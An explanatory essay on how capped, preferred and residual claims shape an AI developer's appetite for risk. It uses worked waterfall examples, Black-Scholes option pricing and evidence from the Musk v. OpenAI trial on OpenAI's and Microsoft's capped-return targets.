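# How capped and layered investor payoffs affect an AI developer's appetite for risk

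## Who gets what when an AI developer succeeds or fails

Several groups usually hold claims on a company that builds advanced AI systems, meaning contractual rights to part of what the company is worth or earns. Lenders expect repayment, investors and staff hold shares or something close to shares, and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a charity also has a stake. A capped claim stops growing once its holder has received a fixed total. A residual claim is a right to whatever is left after everyone ahead has been paid. Economists have argued since the 1970s that how a claim pays out affects how much risk its holder wants the company to take. That argument became relevant to AI developers when OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, and again when it removed the caps in 2025.

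AI developers commit large sums before they know what they will get back. When OpenAI (2019) set up its capped company, it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The returns on such spending can range from a total loss to a very large profit. If a system does harm, much of the damage falls on outsiders who have no financial stake in the company, so its owners have less reason to take that damage into account.

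*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Fried and Reiter, explains that OpenAI capped its investors' returns and left control with its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints every director even though the caps are gone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left its investors' returns uncapped and gave a trust the power to elect most of its board.

### One company, three sale prices

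The differences between claims are easiest to see when someone buys the whole company. A small AI developer might have five sets of claim holders. A bank has lent it $40 million and is repaid first. An early investor paid $40 million for preferred stock, the usual instrument of venture capital. The stock carries a liquidation preference, which is a right to get a set amount back, in this case the original $40 million, before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The investor may instead convert, which means giving up the preference for 20 per cent of what remains after the loan is repaid, and will do so whenever the 20 per cent is worth more.

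A later investor paid 30 for a 30 per cent share, but can never receive more than 90. The founders and staff own 50 per cent as ordinary shares. A charity, which put in no money, comes last and collects whatever the capped investor's 30 per cent would have earned above 90. The order in which these holders are paid is called the waterfall.

| Holder | Terms | Sale at 50 | Sale at 200 | Sale at 1,000 |
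|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 40, before anyone else | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Investor with liquidation preference | 40 back, or 20% | 10 | 40 | 192 |
| Capped investor | 30%, at most 90 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Ordinary shareholders | 50% | 0 | 75 | 480 |
| Charity | the capped investor's excess | 0 | 0 | 198 |

At 200, 160 is left after the loan is repaid. The preferred investor would get a fifth of that, or 32, by converting, so it keeps the 40 instead. The capped investor and the ordinary shareholders split the remaining 120 in the ratio 30 to 50. At 1,000, the preferred investor converts. The capped investor's 30 per cent would be 288, of which 198 goes to the charity.

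The lender's payoff rises with the sale price until the price reaches 40, then stays flat. The preferred investor's payoff rises between 40 and 80, stays flat until the price reaches 240, and then rises by 20 cents for each extra dollar. Ordinary shareholders get nothing below 80, but above that their payoff rises without limit. The capped investor's payoff also starts to rise at 80, but it reaches its cap at a price of 340. The charity gets nothing until the price passes 340, and its payoff rises from there.

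Apart from the cap and the charity, these terms are close to what venture investors sign. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts behind 213 investments in 119 young companies, nearly all in the United States and most from the late 1990s. Convertible preferred stock appeared in 204 of the investments. In 98 per cent, the investors' preference was at least as large as the sum they had put in, and in 82 investments the stock was "participating", meaning the holder received both the preference and a share of the remainder. The contracts came from 14 firms the researchers knew, which were probably better than average. According to Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a limit on what a startup's owners could earn was practically unheard of before OpenAI's. Even lenders to startups often ask for a warrant, an option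 to buy the company's shares, so that a few big successes can make up for the defaults.

### Why the kinks matter

A kink is a point where the payout line changes slope. A holder who cares only about the average payout has no reason to prefer a safe plan to a risky one with the same average outcome, unless the risky plan's possible outcomes fall on both sides of a kink.

Suppose the managers can either sell the company today for 340 or make a capability bet, a costly attempt at a more powerful AI system. The bet will leave the company worth either 40 or 640 with equal odds, so its average value is still 340. The lender gets 40 in every case. Ordinary shareholders get 150 from the sale and either nothing or 300 from the bet, which also averages 150. The preferred investor averages 60 either way. But the capped investor gives up a certain 90 for an even chance of 90 or nothing, losing 45 on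 average. That 45 goes to the charity, which gets nothing from the sale but has an even chance of 90 from the bet.

Economists call the capped investor's payoff concave around that price, meaning that the investor gets less on average when the company's possible values are more spread out around the same average. The charity's payoff is convex there, so it gains on average from the wider spread.

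A capped investor can favour risk when the company is doing badly. At a sale price of 80, the lender and the preferred investor get their money back in full and nobody else gets anything. If the managers instead gamble on an even chance of 0 or 160, the lender and the preferred investor expect 20 each instead of 40, while ordinary shareholders expect 25 and the capped investor expects 15. The ordinary shareholders and the capped investor would like to gamble because they have nothing to lose. This is called risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier project because others bear much of the loss if it fails. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, traces the idea to Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who argued in 1976 that the owner of a heavily indebted firm has reason to make excessively risky investments, since creditors absorb the failures. Capped investors are therefore cautious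 when the company's value is near the cap, but rather keen on risk when it is so low that they would receive little or nothing.

Options are a compact way to describe these payoffs. A call option is the right to buy something later at a price fixed now, called the strike. Suppose an option gives its holder the right to buy a share for 100 in a year's time. If the share is equally likely to end the year at 80 or 120, the option pays nothing or 20, an average of 10. If the share is equally likely to end at 50 or 150, the option pays nothing or 50, an average of 25. The share is worth 100 on average in both cases, but its volatility, a measure of how widely its value may vary, is roughly 20 per cent a year in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. Higher volatility benefits the holder because a larger rise increases the payoff, while a larger fall still leaves it at zero.

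The charity in the example holds something close to a call option on 30 per cent of the company, with a strike at a company value of 340. The capped investor has in effect given that option away.

Weiss, a legal scholar, applies the same reasoning to safety. In his example, a startup worth 100 has two equal owners, each with a veto over safety matters. The managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to 120, for instance by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to 90 because of its cost. The company gains 5 on average, so an uncapped owner gains 2.5 and agrees. An owner whose payout is capped at 50 already has a stake worth 50, so the feature can only reduce the payout, by 2.5 on average. An owner capped at 5 gets 5 either way and is indifferent, while an owner capped at 500 has the same incentive as an uncapped one. Weiss concludes that a cap can turn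 an owner against a safety measure that is good for the company and for society.

The conclusion depends on safety being the gamble. Much safety spending (money, computing power, staff time or delay used to make harm less likely or smaller) is instead meant to narrow the range of outcomes. Suppose spending 20 on safety would turn the earlier capability bet, with its even chance of 40 or 640, into a certain 320. The capped investor's expected payout would rise from 45 to 84, but ordinary shareholders' would fall from 150 to 140, so they would rather keep the bet. A cap near the company's likely value therefore makes its holder prefer a narrower range of outcomes, and whether that helps safety depends on which choice has the wider range. If the cap is far above any likely value, as critics said of OpenAI's first one at 100 times the investment, it has little effect either way.

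### Money and the right to decide

A claim's payoff affects what a company does only if the claim's holder, or someone with a similar payoff, has a say in the company's decisions. A claim gives its holder a right to money, called a cash right. Contracts can separate cash rights from control rights, which are rights to decide, such as a vote or a board seat.

Hart explains why the distinction matters. He starts from the theorem of Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller (1958) that, with no taxes and no problems of incentives or information, how a firm raises money does not affect its value. Jensen and Meckling replied that managers behave differently depending on how much of the firm they own. Hart accepts this effect but finds the explanation incomplete, because a company could pay its managers according to its total value, and then it would not matter to them who held which claim. But nobody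 can write a contract in advance that covers every decision, such as whether to change research direction or replace the chief executive, so the parties agree on who will decide. Roughly, shareholders decide while the firm can pay its debts, and creditors gain that power when it defaults.

Fioriti, Hernández Chanto and Ordóñez Calafi (2025) point out in *Decision rights, capital structure, and efficiency* that decision rights are valuable even to people who care only about cash, because whoever decides can change the odds of the different cash outcomes. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) model an investor who cares only about money and an entrepreneur who also values the non-monetary side of the project. A founder with a mission fits the description of the entrepreneur reasonably well.

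In the contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg collected, control depends on the company's performance. Investors had a majority of board seats in 25 per cent of cases, founders in 14 per cent, and neither side in the rest. In 18 per cent of cases, investors would take over the board if the company did badly. If it did very well, they would lose most of their power, because 95 per cent of the contracts automatically converted their stock into ordinary shares on a large enough stock-market listing, typically one priced at three times what they had paid.

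Rights to payoffs and rights to control need not go together. *Venture Capital Meets Contract Theory*, an article in the *Review of Finance*, argues that investors with the steepest payoffs should often have less control, so that they do not interfere too much. Anthropic's filing for its 2026 stock-market listing provides an extreme example of this separation. Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* that a single special share, controlled by seven people, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes.

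### How an investor's payoff reaches the managers

Investors can influence an AI developer's appetite for risk most directly through its board. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the strategy, and investors who choose directors tend to pick people who see risk as they do.

Investors can also influence a company without votes by providing money in stages. In nearly 15 per cent of Kaplan and Stromberg's cases, investors paid only part of the promised sum at the start, and the rest depended on later results or actions. More commonly, a startup has to come back for another round, and a refusal by its existing investors puts others off. Weiss gives an example in which the people in charge care only about the good of society. Their product would do society 5 units of good as it stands and 15 with a safety feature. Their investor, whose money they cannot replace, threatens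 to cut off funding unless they release it now. Closing the company would do 0 units of good, so they release the product without the feature, and society is 10 units worse off than it would have been with it. If the unfinished product had been harmful, they would have let the company close.

Computing power can serve the same purpose as cash, and the largest AI developers often get both from the same companies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement in which Google offered Anthropic a further $20 billion in financing, subject to conditions, of which $10 billion remained after Google bought shares around the listing. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, has offered to lend it money for some of the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. Such a company's attitude to risk depends on its combined claims as supplier, potential lender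 and shareholder, and a cap on the shares alone would affect only one of them.

Managers may also hold claims like the investors'. Startups pay modest salaries and make up the difference in equity, so the payoffs to founders and senior researchers have the same kinks. OpenAI's 2019 design capped returns for staff as well as investors. Hart's alternative, a pay formula tied to the total value of the company, is possible in theory, but a young company with little cash has few ways to pay people except in shares.

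Venture investors also take seriously the threat that founders will leave. About 70 per cent of the contracts in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample barred founders from joining a competitor, and 41 per cent made them forfeit some shares if they left early. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which had full formal control of the business, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Fried and Reiter's count, 700 of 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. It is hard to know how many were thinking of their equity and how many of Altman or their colleagues. Meanwhile, investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero. Five days after the dismissal the board took Altman back, and three of the four directors who had supported the removal lost their seats.

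## What OpenAI's contracts promised, 2019 to 2025

The capped investor in the earlier example had a single cap, and the charity collected everything beyond it. OpenAI's actual contracts were more complicated. Each investor negotiated its own cap, the largest investor's cap was due to grow every year from 2025, and the charity held two claims, one that ranked equally with the investors' claims and one that was paid after them. Outsiders learned most of this in 2026, when lawyers questioned witnesses about the terms at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

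### The cap OpenAI announced

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new limited partnership, OpenAI LP. The charity ran the business as general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners, who received a share of the proceeds in return for their money or work. According to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous online summary of the court filings, the charity gave the partnership nearly all of its intellectual property and kept an uncapped right to whatever was left after the other partners were paid.

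OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a multiple it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. Anything above the caps would belong to the charity. TechCrunch calculated on the day of the announcement that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after the stake had returned $1 billion.

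OpenAI set up the partnership to raise more capital while still serving its mission. It capped returns so that most of the value it created would benefit everyone, and it expected that value, if it succeeded, to far exceed what it would owe its investors and staff. It also designed the partnership to put its mission ahead of investors' returns. Weiss interprets the cap as partly an attempt to stop owners from favouring financial performance over the public interest.

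A cap shares the gains as long as it is below what the company is eventually worth, but it tempers the pursuit of profit only if it is near the company's likely value, as in the earlier example. A cap of 100 times the investment could share the gains very well while hardly tempering the pursuit of profit.

The first investors seem to have thought little about the cap. Khosla Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to a Fortune (2026) profile of its founder, Vinod Khosla. This was twice as large as any initial investment he had made in 40 years, and he sent his backers a letter of apology explaining that he knew the deal looked "foolhardy". If the stake had been an ordinary 5 per cent that was never diluted, it would have reached its cap when OpenAI was worth $100 billion. The risk of losing the whole $50 million was much more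 immediate.

TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a copy of a news site's guide to the trial exhibits, describes the term sheet that Sam Altman sent Musk in August 2018. In a large purple box at the top, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose everything and would be wise to treat the investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also told them that it might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could reinvest all its cash in research. The directors owed their duties to the charity alone.

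OpenAI's capped investors had a maximum return but no guaranteed minimum and no payment date. Unlike lenders, they could not demand payment, because the company had no duty to pay them.

Investors and staff also signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, took priority even if they lost their entire stake. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on any decision about payouts. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors then received little or nothing. On paper, then, the charity could have sacrificed the capped holders' money for safety without breaking any promise to them.

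### The targets that came out at trial

OpenAI's contracts used the term "target redemption amount" for the most that a capped holder could receive. A holder who had received the full amount had no further claim on the company. The name sounds like a forecast, and some press coverage mistakenly treated it as one.

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years, and sued over its turn from charity to business. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission (Fortune, 2026; OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The trial's exhibits and testimony remain the best public record of who was owed what.

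One exhibit concerned the University of Michigan, whose endowment had invested $20 million. The Next Web reported that its target was $2 billion, or 100 times the investment, the same multiple OpenAI had announced for its first round. Pignolet reports in *The Detroit News* that the endowment invested before Microsoft put in its first $1 billion in 2019. The old contract allowed the university to receive at most $2 billion and did not promise any payment. Both articles nevertheless describe the stake as worth $2 billion, either now or when OpenAI lists its shares.

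Microsoft targeted a $92 billion return on its investment of about $13 billion in OpenAI, according to a memo that its president, Brad Smith, sent the board in January 2023. Elon Musk's lawyers showed the memo to the jury in the Oakland trial. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* and Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026) all reported the target.

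Ithildin breaks the $92 billion down by investment, citing the judge's January 2026 order and a joint statement filed before the trial. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 with a target of $20 billion, $2 billion in 2021 with a target of $12 billion, and $10 billion in 2023 with a target of $60 billion. The targets add up to $92 billion, which is some reason to trust the breakdown. They also fit what was public before the trial. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". The post suggests that OpenAI was less a capped-profit company than one that negotiated caps with its investors.

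The multiples fell, as OpenAI had predicted, but the amounts invested grew much faster than the multiples shrank. In mid-2019 Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85 per cent of the partners' contributions, according to court documents that GeekWire obtained, so everyone else had contributed about $176 million. A cap of 100 times limited the returns on that money to less than $18 billion. Microsoft's last $10 billion was capped at only 6 times, but it put another $60 billion ahead of the charity's residual.

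The staff's claim was even larger. Employees held profit units instead of ordinary shares, and the units were capped like the investors' stakes. Ithildin, citing the joint pre-trial statement, reports a target of $150 billion, granted in January 2023 to Aestas LLC, the company through which the staff held their interests. Staff received their units for work instead of cash, so their target can't be expressed as a multiple of money invested, as the investors' caps can. The split of the $150 billion among individuals is not public, but Altman had no direct share. He told Musk in 2018 that he would probably take no equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted", and in 2022 that he had never had any.

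The remaining figures come from the testimony of Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofits, whom Musk's side called as a witness. He testified, Luciano-Adams reports, that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before every holder had received its target. The charity's target was $6.08 billion, which was 100 times the agreement's $60.8 million valuation of the intellectual property it contributed, and the same multiple that the first investors had on their cash.

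| Claim | Contribution | Target | Multiple | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 | Trial exhibit, reported by The Next Web |
| Charity's own target | Technology valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 | Schizer's testimony, reported by Luciano-Adams |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | Court filings, summarised by Ithildin |
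| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | The same |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 | The same |
| Microsoft, total | $13 billion | $92 billion | 7 | Board memo shown in court, reported by Bloomberg and others |
| Staff | Work | $150 billion | n/a | Court filings, summarised by Ithildin |
| Everything ahead of the residual | n/a | $275 billion | n/a | Schizer's testimony, reported by Luciano-Adams |

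The best-supported figures are Microsoft's total and Michigan's target, which come from documents shown or filed in court. Schizer's numbers are one side's expert interpretation of a contract, reported in a single news article. The staff's target and the breakdown of Microsoft's total come from an anonymous summary, although it cites the filings by paragraph.

Schizer's $275 billion total seems to include the staff's $150 billion. Subtracting the targets of Microsoft, the staff and the charity from that total leaves about $27 billion for the other investors, which is enough to cover a first round capped at under $18 billion and some later investment at lower multiples. If the total did not include the staff's share, the other investors would have been owed about $177 billion, which is hard to reconcile with how little they had invested by 2019.

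### The order of payment

With these figures, the waterfall has two main stages. OpenAI first pays the investors, the staff and the charity until each has received its target, which takes $275 billion. The charity then receives everything else.

If OpenAI had paid out exactly $275 billion in 2024, before any of the targets began to grow, the charity would have received $6 billion, or about 2 per cent. If it had paid out $500 billion, the charity would have received the same $6 billion plus a residual of $225 billion, 46 per cent in all. Schizer told the jury that the charity was getting only about 2 per cent of the $275 billion while Microsoft got 15 times as much, and asked whether Microsoft's contribution was 15 times as important. The comparison is correct for the first stage, and the charity would have received only about 2 per cent if OpenAI did fairly well. But if OpenAI did extremely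 well, most of the charity's gain would have come from the residual, which the comparison leaves out.

The second stage also makes OpenAI's structure more extreme than the earlier example, in which founders and staff kept half of every extra dollar however high the price went. Once payouts passed $275 billion, investors and staff would all have reached their caps, though not necessarily at the same point, and only the charity would have gained from a further rise. In principle, capping staff as well as investors affected managers' appetite for risk much more than capping investors alone would have done.

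How OpenAI would have divided the first $275 billion is less certain. In January 2023, before the deal closed, the news site Semafor reported that Microsoft would take 75 per cent of the profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would receive 49 per cent, the other investors 49 per cent and the charity 2 per cent. If those terms were final, Microsoft would have recovered its $13 billion once OpenAI had distributed about $17 billion, and would have reached its $92 billion after roughly $179 billion. The 2 per cent matches the charity's share in Schizer's account, but the trial coverage does not confirm the 75 and 49 per cent shares.

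If the report was right, Microsoft's claim resembled a loan at first, because Microsoft took most of the early profit, and then a capped share. That gave Microsoft some protection against a disappointing outcome. If OpenAI had distributed only $20 billion over its lifetime, Microsoft would have recovered its money and a little more, while the staff, whose target was the largest, would have had to share the remaining few billion with the other investors.

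OpenAI could also decide when to pay investors. Directors without a stake voted on payouts, and the company could instead reinvest its cash indefinitely. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 cited by GeekWire, "Major Decisions", including distributions to partners, mergers and changes of structure, needed the approval of limited partners holding a majority of the contributions. With 85 per cent of the contributions, Microsoft could block any of these decisions on its own, but it could not order a payout.

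### A ceiling that moved

A fixed cap on returns is worth less the longer an investor waits to be paid, and OpenAI's investors might have had to wait a long time, so the 2023 agreement let the cap rise. *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that year that the caps would grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* noted that OpenAI had never acknowledged the change, but Smith's memo to Microsoft's board confirmed it. According to Luciano-Adams, Microsoft's $92 billion cap was to increase with inflation and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it.

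Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out in court that the increases would more than double Microsoft's $92 billion target in less than four years. At 20 per cent a year, before inflation, the target would double in about 3.8 years and reach $191 billion after four increases.

It is not clear which targets grew. The reports of the memo apply the 20 per cent increase to all $92 billion, but Ithildin applies it only to the $60 billion target from 2023. Schizer spoke of increases for investors in general. If only the $60 billion target grew, the total payable before the charity's residual would have risen from $275 billion to about $339 billion after four increases. If all of Microsoft's target grew, the total would have reached $374 billion, and if every holder's target grew, about $570 billion. A $500 billion payout at that point would have left the charity $161 billion, $126 billion or nothing,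 respectively.

This is why Schizer complains that the increases came at the expense of the charity's residual. The charity kept its right to everything above the ceiling, but OpenAI had to grow by as much as 20 per cent a year to keep the ceiling from moving further out of reach. A company whose value was multiplying could easily grow that fast, but if its value had levelled off, the rising ceiling would gradually have made the capped investors close to ordinary owners and the charity's residual unlikely to pay out.

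The growth clause also changed the investors' incentives. Once the company can pay a fixed cap in full, an investor gains nothing from further growth and has reason to press for a payout. An investor whose cap rises by 20 per cent a year can wait, and still has some interest in growth as long as the company is not certain to be able to pay the higher cap. The rising cap therefore weakened the caution that a fixed cap produces as returns approach it. It may also have made investors more patient about safety work that delayed revenue, though it is unknown whether anyone at Microsoft saw it this way.

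### What lay outside the cap

The cap limited what Microsoft could receive as an investor in the partnership, but not what it could earn as OpenAI's supplier and licensee.

Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on how capable that technology became. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to be the preferred partner for commercialising OpenAI's technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human intellectual abilities and can act on its own. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology. According to GeekWire, the terms in force before October 2025 would have cut Microsoft off from future models if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had achieved AGI.

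Molo, by contrast, told the jury that the 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's access to include AGI. The two accounts may concern different rights, since access to research and access to future commercial models could end at different times.

In either case the clause concerned technology and did not affect the $92 billion ceiling. It still gave Microsoft an unusual payoff. Better models made Microsoft's cloud and software businesses more valuable, but if OpenAI's board declared the models too advanced to share, OpenAI's success could become a commercial loss for its largest investor. That board belonged to the charity, which had a financial interest in the decision as well as a mission, because ending Microsoft's access would have left more of the business for OpenAI.

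A second agreement gave Microsoft 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Muppidi and Holmes, in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, put the possible total at $135 billion through 2030 if OpenAI met its long-term sales goals, which is more than the $92 billion target. A share of revenue is payable even when the company makes no profit, so Microsoft would have received it well before the first stage of the waterfall had paid out much. The holder of such a claim wants sales soon and cares much less than an ordinary shareholder about what it costs to win them.

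### Whether the caps constrained anyone

At the trial, William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, reminded Musk of his earlier testimony that OpenAI had not broken its agreements so long as investors' profits were capped. "It depends on how high the cap is," Musk replied (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). He added that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was really a for-profit. Jared Birchall, who handled Musk's affairs, had already called the term sheet a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" when it arrived in 2018.

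Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was no more impressed. In July 2019 she wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies. She was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make far more money from Azure, its cloud computing business, than from the capped return. GeekWire found the email among the exhibits, which Musk's side had selected to support its case. It is still strong evidence, because Hood was writing privately to colleagues about an investment that Microsoft was about to announce and had no reason to belittle the cap.

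Hood's email also supports Weiss's general argument that a cap can temper only investors who mainly want the capped return. Weiss argues that large technology companies usually invest in AI startups for other reasons, such as early access to technology and talent or new customers for their own products. Nadella's motives fit this description. In an April 2022 email that Musk's lawyers read to the jury, he worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft.

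There is some evidence of commercial pressure in the same years. Mira Murati, who later became OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in notes from 2022 that people inside the company cited $100 million in revenue more than any other goal. Altman had told staff that Microsoft wanted to see that figure before investing up to $10 billion more. The cap did not prevent Microsoft from attaching that demand to its next investment.

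Microsoft defended the size of its target by pointing to the risk. When Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella answered that Molo should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" He added that Microsoft had spent heavily on computing beyond the $13 billion, and that such an early investor in an ordinary company might have expected a larger stake. This is a fair defence of the target, because a sevenfold ceiling on an investment that could easily have failed is not obviously generous, and many venture investors would have refused it. But it does not rebut Musk's objection that a ceiling so high left OpenAI to behave like any other business.

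OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had ever promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and argued that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Altman had given another answer in 2022, when he texted Musk that OpenAI saw no alternative to the capped structure that would raise the capital it needed and keep a way of giving AGI to humanity. Bret Taylor, who chairs the charity, testified that the mission was still "front-and-center". OpenAI also called three experts to answer Schizer, according to Local News Matters. Compass Lexecon (2026), the consultancy that worked with Stanford finance professor Ilya Strebulaev, reported that he testified on the economics of the restructuring and challenged the estimate by Musk's damages expert that the defendants had wrongly gained between $79 billion and $135 billion.

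Hood was probably right about 2019. OpenAI was valued at $1 billion and had no clear way of making money, so its investors were far below their ceilings and had good reason to behave like ordinary shareholders. Her judgement is less secure for later years. In October 2025, when the company replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares, buyers of its stock valued it at about $500 billion. That was well above the $275 billion that would have satisfied every target in the 2023 agreement. Even if every target had risen once by 20 per cent, the total would have been only $330 billion. By then a great deal of money depended on the caps, and the investors subject to them had a strong reason to want them removed.

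## Pricing the capped claim and the charity's residual as options

Option pricing roughly measures what the caps cost OpenAI's investors and what the charity's right to everything above them was worth. The method dates from the early 1970s, when economists noticed that the claims of lenders and shareholders pay out like options on the company.

### Splitting the company at the ceiling

Let V be the value of the whole company on the day it pays everyone out. Let K be the sum of all the capped holders' targets, $275 billion under the 2023 agreement. The two stages of the waterfall then become:

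Capped holders together: min(V, K)

Charity's residual: max(V − K, 0)

Here min(V, K) is the smaller of V and K, and max(V − K, 0) is the larger of V − K and zero. The two payoffs always add up to V, so for a given V, any increase in one side's payoff reduces the other's by the same amount.

A lender to whom a company owes K also receives min(V, K). The other payoff, max(V − K, 0), is that of a call option on the whole company with strike K. Black and Scholes (1973) pointed out in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* that an ordinary company's bondholders in effect own its assets and have given the shareholders an option to buy them back. Merton (1974) developed this idea into a general theory of risky debt in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*. At OpenAI, the capped holders were in the bondholders' position, and the charity had the option of buying the company from them for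 $275 billion.

The calculations below leave out the charity's own capped claim, which made up only about 2 per cent of K.

One investor's claim takes several options to describe. In Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), Matt Levine quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of Microsoft's terms. It gives the same 75 and 49 per cent shares that Semafor had reported, and adds that the first $194 million of profit would go to earlier investors. Levine did not know the cap and guessed $137.5 billion. With the actual cap of $92 billion, Microsoft's payoff is 75 per cent of a call option with a strike of $0.2 billion, minus 26 per cent of a call with a strike of $17.5 billion, minus 49 per cent of a call with a strike of $179 billion. Each option accounts for one change in the payoff's slope, and the value of the claim is the sum of the three positions.

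### The formula

Earlier formulas for option prices depended on numbers that nobody could observe, such as the return investors expected from the option. Black and Scholes eliminated these numbers by showing how the owner of a share could cancel its risk by selling options on it.

In their example a share costs $15, an option on it costs $5, and the option's price moves by 50 cents for each dollar that the share moves. An investor buys one share and sells two options, which costs $5 in all. If the share rises to $20, the two options together go from $10 to $15.75. If it falls to $10, they go to $5.75. In both cases the position ends up worth $4.25. The small loss shrinks quickly as the move gets smaller, and the options lose value as time passes, which makes up for it. An investor who keeps adjusting the number of options therefore bears no risk, and the position must earn the same interest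 as a safe loan. Otherwise traders could make a certain profit from it. That condition determines the option's price:

C = V × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

C is the option's value today, which for OpenAI is the value of the charity's residual. Here V is the company's value today, K is the ceiling, and T is the number of years until the company pays everyone out. The yearly interest rate on a safe loan is r, σ (sigma) is the company's volatility, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718. Multiplying by e^(−rT) converts a sum due in T years into its value today. N(d) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below d. The capped holders' claim is worth the rest, V − C.

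Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, the ceiling is $275 billion, payout is five years away, the interest rate is 4 per cent and volatility is 30 per cent. Then d₁ is 1.52 and d₂ is 0.85, so N(d₁) is 0.936 and N(d₂) is 0.803. The first term comes to $468 billion. The ceiling of $275 billion is worth $225 billion today, and multiplying that by 0.803 gives $181 billion. The residual is worth the difference, $287 billion, and the capped holders' claim is worth the other $213 billion.

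In the formula, N(d₂) is the probability that the company's value ends above the ceiling, calculated as if that value were expected to grow only at the risk-free interest rate. The formula leaves out the company's actual expected growth, even if its revenue has multiplied, because V already includes the growth that buyers expect.

If the company paid out at once, the charity would get $225 billion, which is $62 billion less than the formula gives for a payout in five years. About $50 billion of the difference comes from the delay rather than from risk, because the fixed ceiling carries no interest. Volatility accounts for the other $12 billion.

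### More volatility moves value to the charity

A company worth exactly $500 billion would pay the capped holders $275 billion and the charity $225 billion. If it were equally likely to be worth $200 billion or $800 billion, the capped holders would get $200 billion or $275 billion, an average of $237.5 billion. The charity would get nothing or $525 billion, an average of $262.5 billion. The company's average value is still $500 billion, but the spread shifts $37.5 billion of it from the capped holders to the charity. A narrower spread, between $400 billion and $600 billion, would shift nothing, because the capped holders would get their full $275 billion either way.

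Press reports put OpenAI's value at about $29 billion when Microsoft made its largest investment in early 2023. If the company had an even chance of ending up worth zero or $58 billion, the charity would get nothing in either case, because both outcomes lie below the ceiling. The option-pricing formula allows for a wider range of outcomes, so it gives the residual some value even at that valuation. The table shows the residual's value in billions of dollars, assuming a fixed ceiling of $275 billion, payout in five years and 4 per cent interest. The middle row uses the valuation from OpenAI's October 2024 fundraising.

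| Company's value | Paid out at once | 30% volatility | 60% volatility | 90% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 157 | 0 | 23 | 64 | 98 |
| 500 | 225 | 287 | 343 | 399 |

Raising volatility from 30 to 60 per cent transfers $56 billion from the capped holders to the charity when the company is worth $500 billion, and $2.5 billion, or nearly 9 per cent of the company, when it is worth $29 billion. The effect is small only when the ceiling is far away relative to how much the company's value can move in the time available. At 60 per cent volatility, the early-2023 residual would have been worth about $0.1 billion with a two-year wait and $9 billion, nearly a third of the company, with a ten-year wait.

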